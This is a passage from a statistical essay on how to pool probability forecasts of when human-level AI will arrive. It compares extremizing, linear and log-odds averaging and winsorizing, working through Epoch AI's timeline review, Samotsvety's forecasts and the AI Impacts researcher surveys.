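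Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore define extremizing as moving the pool further from the prior. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) also treats this as the more precise description. In log-odds, the formula becomes

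pooled log-odds = prior + a × (average − prior)

Ordinary extremizing is the special case where the prior is 50%. Each forecast already includes the prior, so n forecasts contain it n times, and the formula removes the extra copies. With an extremizing factor of 1.5, a 10% prior for arrival after 2050 would raise panel A's pooled probability from 25.9% to 38.2%. A prior of 25.9% would leave it unchanged, and an 80% prior would lower it to 9.3%.

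Analysts can often take a forecast's prior from past frequencies, such as the share of loans that default. Human-level AI has no such record, but an analyst could instead use how long people have tried without success. Laplace's rule of succession initially treats every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After n years without success, it puts the probability of no success in the next m years at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, AI research has gone 70 years without reaching human level, so the rule gives a post-2050 prior of 71/95, or 75%. With this prior, an extremizing factor of 1.5 lowers panel A's figure to 10.7%.

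That prior is based only on AI's age, and it depends heavily on when the count starts. Counting from 2012, when deep neural networks began to dominate image recognition, lowers the prior to 38% and raises the extremized figure to 20.7%. An analyst could instead use an earlier pooled forecast of the same question, or the forecasts of well-calibrated people who haven't studied AI. Both would already reflect a lot of evidence about AI, which might be an advantage.

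For a full timeline, the prior should also change with the date. Ordinary extremizing uses a prior of 50% at every date, which implies a 50% chance that AI arrives immediately and a 50% chance that it never does, a prior that nobody holds. A realistic prior curve is better, but extremizing relative to it separately at each date can make the extremized cumulative probability fall over time, which is impossible. At a factor of 1.5, this happens wherever the prior's log-odds rise more than three times as fast as those of the original pool.

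### Evidence that everyone has already seen

Extremizing is meant to correct for the independent evidence lost when forecasts are averaged. The main objection to extremizing AI forecasts is that the forecasters may have little independent evidence, because they read many of the same papers and arguments and often know one another's numbers.

Ordinary extremizing counts shared evidence too heavily. Suppose AI progress stalls, and every member of panel A multiplies their odds of late arrival by 4. If the analyst had already pooled the forecasts and extremized them by a factor of 1.5 to get 17.1%, multiplying those odds by 4 gives 45%. If the members update first and the analyst then pools and extremizes by the same factor, the result is 62%, because extremizing also multiplies the stall's effect on the log-odds by 1.5. Extremizing therefore does not preserve external Bayesianity, the property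 that updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same result. That property was the main theoretical argument for averaging log-odds on a single yes-or-no question.

Updating the prior for the stall as well, from 50% to 80%, brings the second answer back to 45%. So the best prior to push away from is the forecast based on the shared evidence alone. If AI forecasters share most of their evidence, that forecast may already be close to the pooled forecast, and extremizing will change little.

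Shared evidence can even justify moving the pool back towards the prior. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example with loans. Two experts start with no idea how often borrowers default, and each sees the outcomes of two past loans, one of them shared. The first expert saw two defaults and puts the chance that the next borrower defaults at 75%. The second saw the shared default and one repaid loan, and says 50%. Between them they saw two defaults in three loans, which justifies 60%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%, which is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

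Defenders of extremizing can reply that the factor should depend on how much the forecasters share. In a model where n equally informed experts have information with correlation ρ, the weights that Lichtendahl and colleagues derive add up to

n / [(n − 1)ρ + 1]

This is n when the experts' information is uncorrelated and 1 when it is identical. Panel A of the table uses it as a factor, with a prior of 50%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model uses a different scale from log-odds and includes a further adjustment that can raise the factor.

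| Correlation of information | Factor | Post-2050 probability | Post-2100 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 14.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 21.1% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 25.9% | 9.4% |

Adding forecasters doesn't help much when they share most of their information. At a correlation of 0.75, the factor can't exceed 1.33, however many people join the panel.

Some evidence from other subjects supports adjusting the factor in this way. Tetlock and Gardner found that extremizing did little for teams of superforecasters, who were good at sharing information. But sharing data may not entirely remove the need for it. Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three statistical models trained on the same records, in separate tests on loan defaults and defective used cars. Their best-fitting combination was further from the base rate than the simple average in about 80%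 of cases. It also gave the most accurate model extra weight, so the effect of shared data is hard to separate from that of unequal weights.

Those combinations could be fitted to tens of thousands of known outcomes. An analyst of AI timelines would have to guess the correlation, and the forecasts are an ambiguous guide to it. A1's 3% and A5's 90% might reflect very different evidence, which would favour a larger factor, or different priors combined with the same evidence. In the second case, the forecasters have no common prior to push away from, so the argument for extremizing doesn't apply.

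## Are the forecasters rival models or readers of the same evidence?

The amount of evidence that forecasters share affects both the extremizing factor and the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. If each forecast comes from a different model of how AI will develop, and only one model is right, the analyst should average probabilities. If each forecaster has already weighed all the models, and everyone is reading much the same evidence, the case for log-odds is stronger. Some people who normally average log-odds accept this distinction and average probabilities when the models' assumptions exclude one another. Critics doubt that real forecasts fit clearly into one case or the other.

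### Five models and five judgments

Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the rule into practice in a 2023 review of published timelines for transformative or general AI. The review has five forecasts that come from explicit models and five that are people's overall judgments. Epoch averaged the models' probabilities and the judgments' log-odds, and an appendix gives the reasons. Each model starts from different assumptions, so the probability of arrival breaks down as

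P(arrival) = P(model 1's assumptions) × P(arrival | model 1's assumptions) + … + P(model 5's assumptions) × P(arrival | model 5's assumptions)

This is a linear pool in which each model's weight is the probability that its assumptions are true. Epoch combined the judgments "according to forecasting best practices" because they are experts' all-things-considered views. That justification rests on the method's record rather than on anything about the five forecasters.

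Eight staff members supplied the weights. The table shows the published figures converted to probabilities of late arrival. All the forecasts date from early 2023 or before, and some are badly out of date. The Metaculus median, for instance, was 2039 then and had moved to October 2032 by July 2026.

| Forecast | Weight in its group | Post-2050 | Post-2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 53% | 22% |
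| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 89% | 80% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 92% | 79% |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 92% | 85% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 75% | 12% |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety (forecasting team) | 0.40 | 40% | 11% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 37% | 17% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 40% | 3% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 56% | 33% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 60% | 26% |

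Cotra's biological anchors model estimates how much computation a human-level system would need, using the brain and evolution as guides, and when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model extends Laplace's rule of succession by treating AI research as a long run of failed trials. The phase transitions model is based on how often the world economy has shifted to a faster mode of growth. The insights-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries people have already made, and the last model estimates when it will be possible to scan and emulate a human brain.

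### What the choice of average changes

Applying each method directly to these figures gives the results below. They differ by up to three points from Epoch's totals, which come from gamma curves fitted to each forecast.

| Method | Models, post-2050 | Models, post-2100 | Judgments, post-2050 | Judgments, post-2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 71% | 49% | 43% | 14.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 76% | 49% | 43% | 12.3% |
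| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 85% | 48% | 39% | 5.0% |
| Weighted median | 53% to 75% | 22% | 40% | 11% |
| Unweighted median | 89% | 79% | 40% | 17% |
| Published total | 73% | 46% | 43% | 12% |

For the five models, averaging log-odds gives the fatter tail after 2050 because the most confident models favor late arrival. All five give late arrival a probability above 50%, and three put it near 90%. In panel A, averaging log-odds gave the thinner tail because the most confident forecasters expected AI early.

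The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both put 49% of the probability after 2100, but only because the models' forecasts happen to balance around 50% at that date. Biological anchors and brain emulation, which together have 53% of the weight, put 22% and 12% after 2100, while the other three models put about 80% there. The two averages could differ at later dates. For example, if the first two models had fallen to 1% and the other three to 70%, the linear pool would be 33% and the geometric mean of odds 12%.

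The median does badly with a split like this. The weighted median gives 22% after 2100, but it would jump to 79% if four percentage points of weight moved from biological anchors to the models with later forecasts. After 2050 it has no single value, because biological anchors has exactly half the weight and the median could fall anywhere between its 53% and the next model's 75%.

The judgments are much closer together. Between 37% and 60%, log-odds rise almost linearly with probability, so the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds agree after 2050. After 2100 they differ by 2.5 points, and about half of that gap comes from Cotra's 3%. Without that forecast, and with the weights rescaled, the linear pool is 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds is 16.1%. The 3% may be one of the figures that Epoch filled in from fitted curves because forecasters hadn't stated them.

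Epoch warns that its pooled timelines are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method. That is true if the median is one of the options, but if the choice is only between the two averages, the weights matter far more. Depending on which staff member's weights are used, the models' linear pool gives a probability of 31% to 67% after 2100. The choice between the models and the judgments matters most, since the models give about 49% after 2100 and the judgments give 12% to 15%.

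### Do the models exclude one another?

The formula in the appendix assumes that exactly one model's assumptions are true, but biological anchors and semi-informative priors don't obviously conflict. Davidson's semi-informative priors model estimates what someone should expect if they know little more than when AI research began, how its inputs have grown and that it hasn't yet succeeded. Cotra's biological anchors model adds information about computation. A person could accept both, starting with Davidson's forecast and revising it with Cotra's information. In that case, averaging the two still gives weight to the forecast from before the revision, which makes the tail too fat.

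One reasonable reply is that Cotra's model may be worthless, in which case a sensible person would fall back on the starting point, semi-informative priors. The weight on biological anchors is then the chance that its extra information can be trusted, and a linear pool is appropriate again. But on this reading, semi-informative priors should get its weight because more detailed models might fail. Staff were asked a slightly different question, which was how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate.

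Brain emulation doesn't fit the formula because it is only one way of getting transformative AI, and ordinary machine learning may get there first. Epoch suggests treating its dates as an upper limit on arrival if other routes fail or are very slow. With two routes, AI arrives late only if both are late. If the routes were independent, the 22% and 12% probabilities of arrival after 2100 would multiply to 2.6%, which is lower than any average of the two. Epoch points out that they are unlikely to be independent, because progress in machine learning affects both the means and the incentive to emulate brains. Even so, a second route should make late arrival less likely, but averaging in its forecast can make it look more likely.

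The formula also works only if the list of models is complete. Epoch rescaled the staff's probabilities to add up to 1, which assigns zero probability to all five models being wrong. Suppose someone gave that a 40% chance. The models would then contribute 0.6 × 49%, or 29 percentage points, and the post-2100 probability could be anything from 29% to 69%, depending on what that person expected if all five were wrong.

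The line between models and judgments isn't very firm either. Biological anchors covers possible computing requirements from 10^24 to 10^52 operations, and its overall forecast depends on Cotra's judgment about how to weight the different anchors. The weights in the review are also judgments. Each staff member's weights imply a forecast, and the eight forecasts come from people reading the same five models. By the review's own rule, an analyst might average those forecasts in log-odds. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities makes no practical difference here (47.9% after 2100 instead of 48.0%), but the rule leaves the choice of method open. Epoch does say that the weights needn't reflect anyone's all-things-considered timeline.

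### Why shared evidence favours log-odds

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) sort pooling methods by what information the forecasters have, with no separate category for rival models. They recommend geometric pooling when opinions rest on shared information, and multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging them, when each forecaster has private information. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of reflecting the evidence.

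Dietrich and List are discussing the opinions of several people, so that verdict counts less against the linear pool of models. In the appendix's formula, the models' outputs are conditional probabilities that one person combines, and the laws of probability require averaging them if the assumptions really are exclusive and complete. The verdict is relevant to using a linear pool for the five judgments.

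On a yes-or-no question, multiplicative pooling extremizes the forecast by multiplying the average log-odds by the number of forecasters. With equal weights, pooling the five judgments this way would put the odds of arrival after 2100 at about 1 to 7,400, and nobody believes these five forecasters have enough separate evidence to justify that.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all draw on the same stream of evidence, though some have followed it for longer. A probability starts at 50% and moves up or down as evidence comes in. Each expert sees its value at a random moment, and nobody knows who looked last. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by more when the evidence moved the probability further.

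The essay's argument for the linear pool doesn't apply to this simulation. It assumes that one expert has the best forecast but that you can't tell from the forecasts who that expert is. One expert does have the best forecast here, but the more extreme forecasts tend to come from people who have seen more evidence, and averaging log-odds lets those forecasts count for more. Extremizing adds nothing, because the last person to look already has everyone else's evidence.

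Cotra's 3% deserves its extra influence if it is low because Cotra has studied the subject for longer, but not if it is low only because it comes from extending a fitted curve to 2100.

The weights on the judgments raise a similar problem. They come from asking Epoch staff how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. If only one of the five is calibrated, those probabilities are the right weights for a linear pool. But several forecasters can be calibrated at once if they know different things, and then those numbers may not be the right weights for either average.

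### Samotsvety's eight forecasters

The judgment with the most weight came from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on shorter-range questions. In January 2023, the team met to update its timelines for an AI that can pass a demanding Turing test. It published eight forecasters' answers separately, so readers can see the effect of pooling them.

| Forecaster | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year of 90% |
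|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 75% | 78% | none |
| F3 | 70% | 87% | 2120 |
| F4 | 58% | 93% | 2088 |
| F5 | 73% | 91% | 2075 |
| F6 | 65% | 80% | none |
| F7 | 65% | 80% | 2250 |
| F8 | 50% | 70% | 2200 |
| F9 | 44% | 67% | 2250 |
| Average of probabilities | 63% | 81% | |
| Geometric mean of odds | 63% | 82% | |

The two averages imply a 19.3% and a 17.5% chance of arrival after 2100. They are close because no forecaster's probability is near 0% or 100%.

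Epoch didn't use either of these pools. It fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and took the geometric mean of odds of the eight curves, which gave a probability of 89% by 2100. Fitting the curves therefore lowered the post-2100 probability from 17.5% to 11%, a change more than three times the gap between the two averages.

Two of Samotsvety's footnotes may explain why. F1 and F6 gave no year for 90% because they put the chance that this kind of AI ever arrives at only 80% to 90%. Both had in mind catastrophes that would prevent it. A gamma curve can't represent that view, since it always approaches 100%. The simplest gamma curve assumes a constant arrival rate. When fitted to F1's 75% by 2050, it reaches 98% by 2100, although F1 said 78%. The same method gives 95% for F6, who said 80%. Replacing just these two answers with the curve's values lowers the pooled probability that the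 AI has not arrived by 2100. It falls from 17.5% to about 11% with the geometric mean of odds, and from 19.3% to about 15% with the linear pool. The match with the published 11% is partly luck, because the real curves were compromises between all of each person's answers.

The missing years also distort the average date. Samotsvety gives 2164 as the mean year for 90%, but that mean excludes F1 and F6. Ranking them after everyone else gives a median of 2225. The pool of fitted curves reaches 90% in 2104, more than a century before that median.

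These doubts aren't a reason to start a slow project, either. If a catastrophe prevents AI from ever arriving, a book or research field that needed more time probably doesn't benefit. A funder would want to subtract that part of the tail, but a single post-2100 figure doesn't show how large it is.

### Double counting

The five judgments in the review aren't independent of the models or of one another. Cotra's personal timeline comes from an updated version of the biological anchors model. Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Some Samotsvety forecasters gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule. Some of the team also built their track records on Metaculus, so the pooled Metaculus forecast may include their views.

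F9 gives a 44% chance by 2050, a 67% chance by 2100 and an even chance by 2060, which are exactly the review's figures for Karnofsky. This may be a coincidence, but if F9 borrowed from Karnofsky, the review counted one opinion twice.

An average gives a duplicated view too much weight, which can move the tail either way. Dropping Cotra's judgment because of its link to the biological anchors model would raise the pooled probability of a date after 2100, using the geometric mean of odds, from 12.3% to 16.1%. That is a bigger change than switching to the linear pool would make. Dropping Karnofsky's judgment would lower the probability. Averaging the models' 49% with the judgments' 12% to get 31% would count the models twice, once directly and once through the people who had read them.

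The overlaps also count against extremizing the judgments to 5.0%, which assumes that they contain a good deal of separate evidence.

Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts show that shared reading doesn't guarantee agreement. Most of the team had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Their probabilities for transformative AI within 20 years still ranged from 10% to 70%. People who differ that much after reading the same report probably have different priors or interpret the arguments differently.

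Samotsvety also worried about bias among its own forecasters, since some had joined through social connections and many were involved in effective altruism. It made a separate pool of the five who weren't highly engaged in that movement before joining. They gave AI a 26% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 32% and 73% for all eleven forecasters. Their tail after 2100 was therefore slightly thinner, even though they thought AI was a little less likely in the near term. However, this is a weak test of group influence because it relies on only five people, who took part in the same discussions as the rest.

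Samotsvety's two averages nearly match because the eight forecasts are close together. That could be because the evidence is clear or because the forecasters talked to one another, so we can't conclude much from close agreement within such a group.

### Why the numbers can't settle it

Suppose two forecasters each start with even odds on late arrival and end up at odds of 1 to 8, or 11.1%. The right pooled forecast depends on how much evidence they share.

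| Shared evidence divides the odds by | Each person's private evidence divides them by | Each forecaster | Correct pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 8 | 11.1% | 1.5% |

The linear pool, the geometric mean of odds and the median all give 11.1% in every row. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes the underlying problem with any weighted average. The weight on a forecast applies equally to its shared and private evidence, so the analyst can't fully count the private evidence without overcounting the shared evidence.

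*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the best pooling method shifts gradually from averaging towards something more like voting as forecasters' evidence overlaps less. In its example, the best pooled forecast rises from 2/3 to 4/5 when forecasters have little evidence in common. Most real panels fall somewhere between high and low overlap.

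The forecasts alone don't determine the best pooled forecast. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives an example in which shifting a little probability between possible outcomes changes the best pooled forecast, but changes neither person's forecasts nor how often each pair of forecasts occurs. An analyst would also need either a record of outcomes or some knowledge of what each person had seen, and only the second is available for AI timelines.

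### Asking for reasons

The obvious way to find out which evidence forecasters share is to ask them. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, model each forecaster's information as separate pieces, some of which others also have. Forecasters report one after another to a supervisor, giving both a probability and an explanation. The explanation lets the supervisor separate what is new in each report from what earlier forecasters had already contributed.

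In the second row of the table, the first forecaster would report odds of 1 to 8 and explain that published trends lowered the odds by a factor of 4 and a private source by a factor of 2. When the second forecaster cites the same trends, the supervisor doesn't count them again and divides only by the new factor of 2, which gives odds of 1 to 16, or 5.9%. Without the explanations, the supervisor would have to guess how much of the forecasters' evidence was shared.

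Samotsvety left explanations out of its 2022 forecasts because writing them takes time. Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying each forecaster according to how much their report improves the supervisor's prediction. A forecast without an explanation could earn the same payment for less work, so the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring such forecasts. Under the model's assumptions, nobody then gains by departing from honest forecasts and explanations if the others are honest.

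The payments depend on knowing what happened, which for a date after 2050 means a very long wait. Srinivasan and colleagues also discuss a version for questions with no known answer. Even unpaid explanations would help with AI timelines, though forecasters may write them less carefully.

An easier option is to ask for one extra number. In the method from *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, participants give their own forecast and also what they think the public information alone implies. Dividing each person's own forecast by their public one estimates their private evidence. In the same row of the table, both people would say 1 to 4 for the public evidence and 1 to 8 overall, so each has private evidence worth a factor of 2, and the analyst can count the public part once. Participants may disagree about what is public, so one version of the method relies on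 a small group who are good at judging it.

When forecasters hold rival models, it is more useful to ask how much each person trusts each model and what date they would expect if it were right. If they agree on what each model implies and differ only over which to trust, averaging their probabilities is the same as averaging their weights on the models. Forecasters who disagree about the date even when they assume the same model are reading the same evidence differently, and the case for averaging log-odds applies to that part of the disagreement. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute both explain how they pool AI timelines, but neither formula separates these two kinds of disagreement or corrects for shared sources.

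## Should forecasts of 0% and 100% be taken at face value?

Averaging log-odds only works if people who answer 0% or 100% mean it literally, because a single such answer determines the result. None of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave either answer for 2050 or 2100. Many machine learning researchers do in surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, so those surveys are a harder test of the method.

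### How AI Impacts asks and pools

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading venues gave answers. AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 1,714 people answered this question.
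- Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. 774 people answered this one.

Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so achieving HLMI should mean that FAOL has arrived or is close.

Respondents gave their three points in one of two formats. In the fixed-years format, they gave probabilities for set horizons (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave dates for 10%, 50% and 90%. Nobody could answer 0% or 100% in this second format, so a sceptic had to name a very distant date instead.

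Grace and colleagues combined the fitted gamma curves in an equally weighted linear pool. The 2023 pool reaches 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

Like Metaculus's dates, that 2047 is the median of the pooled curve and not necessarily the middle respondent's date. Readers often mistake it for a typical respondent's view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls it "the median". Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, the middle answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. Among those who answered in the fixed-years format, the middle probability didn't reach 50% until the 40-year horizon, in 2063.

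The FAOL date also gets much less attention than the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

### Comparing the linear pool with a median

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 wave in December 2024. His preferred pool takes the median of the respondents' curves and combines the two questions. Fewer people had answered the FAOL question, so he resampled their answers to give both questions equal weight.

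| Pool | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, linear pool | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His own summary table has 2110 for the middle FAOL date, but his text and the published paper both have 2116.)

The last row of the table changes the question as well as the method, so the table does not show that using the median delays HLMI's 50% date by 26 years or brings FAOL's 80% date forward by seven centuries.

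An equal-weight linear pool of both questions is the average of the two published curves, which allows a fairer comparison. If each linear pool climbs more slowly as time goes on, the dates above limit the probabilities at 2050 and 2100 to fairly narrow ranges. To estimate the median, the table below uses straight lines between the published dates.

| Pool | Post-2050 probability | Post-2100 probability |
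|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 44% to 49% | 20% to 25% |
| FAOL, linear pool | about 80% | 50% to 57% |
| Both questions, linear pool | 62% to 65% | 35% to 41% |
| Both questions, median | about 78% | about 23% |

For the same questions, switching from the linear pool to the median adds roughly 15 percentage points to the probability of arrival after 2050 and removes roughly 15 from the probability of arrival after 2100. The two methods' curves cross somewhere between 2048 and 2103 on the combined question, and they also crossed on every milestone that Adamczewski plotted. Switching methods would therefore shift the relevant estimate one way for a project that pays off in 2060 and the other way for one that pays off in 2110.

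The median row also uses Adamczewski's more flexible curves instead of gamma curves, but the choice of curve barely changes this pooled forecast. He tried a different measure of fit and two other standard curve families (the Weibull and the generalised gamma), and neither change had a dramatic effect. He says he doesn't fully understand why, but his best guess is that most of the gamma fits were acceptable.

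Readers can calculate the exact post-2050 probabilities with Adamczewski's code, which he published as *espai* under the username tadamcz. It has settings for the question, the answer format, the family of curves and the measure of fit.

### The December 2024 wave

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses, according to the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The table lists the 50% dates alongside those from the earlier waves.

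| Wave | HLMI, 50% by | FAOL, 50% by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio doesn't report how AI Impacts pooled the 2024 answers, or any probability for dates after 2050. The 50% dates put the post-2050 probability below 50% for HLMI and above 50% for FAOL, but they don't show whether the tail shrank as the HLMI date moved five years earlier. If the pool is again an average of fitted curves, the 50% date could move earlier mostly because people who already expected HLMI soon changed their forecasts, while the doubters' forecasts stayed the same.

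The answers were also well over a year old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from.

### What respondents wrote

The raw answers, meaning the probabilities people gave in the fixed-years format in 2023, allow a comparison without fitted curves. About 15% of respondents gave an answer at or below the 15th percentile.

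| Question and horizon | Mean | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 0% | 10% | 60% |

In every row, the median is lower than the mean, so it leaves more probability for later arrival. For FAOL, the mean leaves 75.3% for dates more than 50 years away and the median leaves 90%. For HLMI, the mean leaves 45.4% for dates more than 40 years away and the median leaves 50%. The gap is wider for FAOL because most people gave low probabilities, but a minority gave high ones that pull up the mean.

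The year 2050 was 27 years away at the time. Linear interpolation between the horizons puts the probability that HLMI arrives after 2050 at about 58% using the means and 63% using the medians. For FAOL, the probabilities are about 85% and 96%.

#### The format of the question

Changing the question format can matter more than changing the pooling method. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers were 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 50 years for a 90% chance. A straight line between those points gives about a 41% chance that HLMI arrives after 2050, which is 22 points below the median from the fixed-years format. Within the fixed-years format, switching from the mean to the median changed the estimate by about five points.

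Grace and colleagues found the same thing in their fitted curves, where a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away in the fixed-years format and 17 years away in the other. Forecasts in the fixed-years format were later in every wave from 2016 to 2023.

Adamczewski illustrates the effect with the job of retail salesperson. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of people gave a date earlier than 2043 for a 50% chance.

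The published pools mix the two formats. A pool of only fixed-years answers would have a fatter late tail. Analysts cannot use any method of averaging to determine which format elicited people's real beliefs.

### Why averaging log-odds failed

Adamczewski wanted to pool these answers using the geometric mean of odds but couldn't. At almost every date, many of the respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, which made the pooled forecast 0% or 100% as well.

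Some forecasts of 100% result from computer rounding. Suppose a respondent's fitted curve has a constant arrival rate of 50% a year, so the average wait is two years. After 75 years, the probability that HLMI still hasn't arrived is e^(−37.5), or about 5 in 100 quadrillion. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the cumulative probability, which is one minus that number, to exactly 100%, and the log-odds become infinite.

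With more careful arithmetic, this respondent's log-odds of arrival would be 37.5, which would raise the average across 1,714 respondents by only 0.02. Adamczewski notes that the rounding is also lopsided. Computers can store numbers very close to zero far more precisely than numbers very close to one, so they round near-certain forecasts of arrival to 100% but keep equally confident forecasts against it as tiny fractions. The error therefore tends to erase the late tail.

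Better arithmetic can't help when respondents actually answered 0% or 100%. Of those who answered the fixed-years question about FAOL, at least half gave it a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50 years. More than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that retail salespeople's work would be fully automated by 2073.

Fitting a curve to such answers only hides the problem. If someone answers 0% for 10, 20 and 50 years, a curve that puts the 50-year probability at one in a million fits about as well as one that puts it at 1 in 10^60. The log-odds are about −14 for the first curve and −138 for the second. If 15% of the panel had such curves, they would lower the average log-odds by about 2 or about 21, depending on where the fitting software stopped.

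The choice of curve barely changes the linear pool, but the same isn't true of log-odds pooling. The gamma curve that shrank one respondent's 10% tail to 0.02% was off by a factor of 777 in the odds. If 15% of a panel had errors of that size in the same direction, the pooled odds would be off by a factor of 2.7.

### Capping the extreme answers

The usual fix is winsorizing, which replaces values beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 1%, for example, the analyst raises every answer below 1% to 1% and lowers every answer above 99% to 99%. The geometric mean of odds is then always defined, but its value can depend largely on the chosen limit.

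If five hypothetical respondents put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 0%, 0%, 10%, 40% and 75%, their mean is 25% and their median is 10%, similar to the mean and median of the real answers.

| Method | Arrival within 50 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% | 75% |
| Median | 10% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of odds, limit 10% | 23.5% | 76.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, limit 5% | 18.6% | 81.4% |
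| Geometric mean of odds, limit 1% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, limit 0.5% | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, limit 0.1% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, no limit | 0% | 100% |

An analyst could get nearly the linear pool's answer, the median's answer, or something more extreme than either, just by choosing the limit.

The algebra shows what drives this. Let z be the share of respondents who answer 0%, h the share who answer 100%, and ε the limit. Then

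average log-odds = (h − z) × ln[(1 − ε)/ε] + the contribution of everyone else

The logarithm is 2.2 at a limit of 10%, 4.6 at 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, and it keeps growing as the limit approaches zero. If as many people answer 0% as 100%, the two groups cancel out and the limit hardly matters. Otherwise, a smaller limit moves the pooled forecast further toward the larger group's answer. With a very small limit, the result depends almost entirely on which of the two groups is larger, and more moderate answers have almost no effect.

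Over a whole timeline, such a pool would stay close to 0% while forecasts of 0% outnumber forecasts of 100%, then climb towards 100% once the forecasts of 100% are in the majority. The late tail would depend almost entirely on the date of that change. If it happened in 2049, the post-2050 probability would be small, and if it happened in 2060, the post-2050 probability would be close to 100%.

Adamczewski tried several limits on the survey's real answers. For both HLMI and FAOL, limiting forecasts to between about 10% and 90% before averaging their log-odds gave roughly the same result as the linear pool, which averages the probabilities directly.

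Adamczewski considers this an extreme degree of distrust. The fixed-probabilities format asks people for their 10% and 90% dates, so it would be strange to then call those probabilities too extreme to trust. This is a fair criticism of using the linear pool out of distrust for extreme answers. It is weaker against other reasons for using it, such as thinking that one respondent is right but not knowing which. Adamczewski also calls the linear pool a reasonable option, and he rejects winsorizing for headline results because the choice of limit is so subjective and matters so much.

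### Rounding, overconfidence or belief

What the analyst should do with a 0% depends on why someone wrote it.

#### Rounding

A person who thinks in whole percentages will write 0% for anything below 0.5%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers to the questions about human extinction stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She adds that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean.

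She is right about those two methods. If 15% of a panel wrote 0% and all of them meant 0.5%, correcting their answers would raise the mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But rounding is a serious problem for log-odds, because an answer of 0% puts an upper limit on the probability the person had in mind but no lower limit. Someone who wrote 0% might have meant 1 in 300 or 1 in 300 million. The result of a log-odds pool depends on which they meant, and AI Impacts didn't ask.

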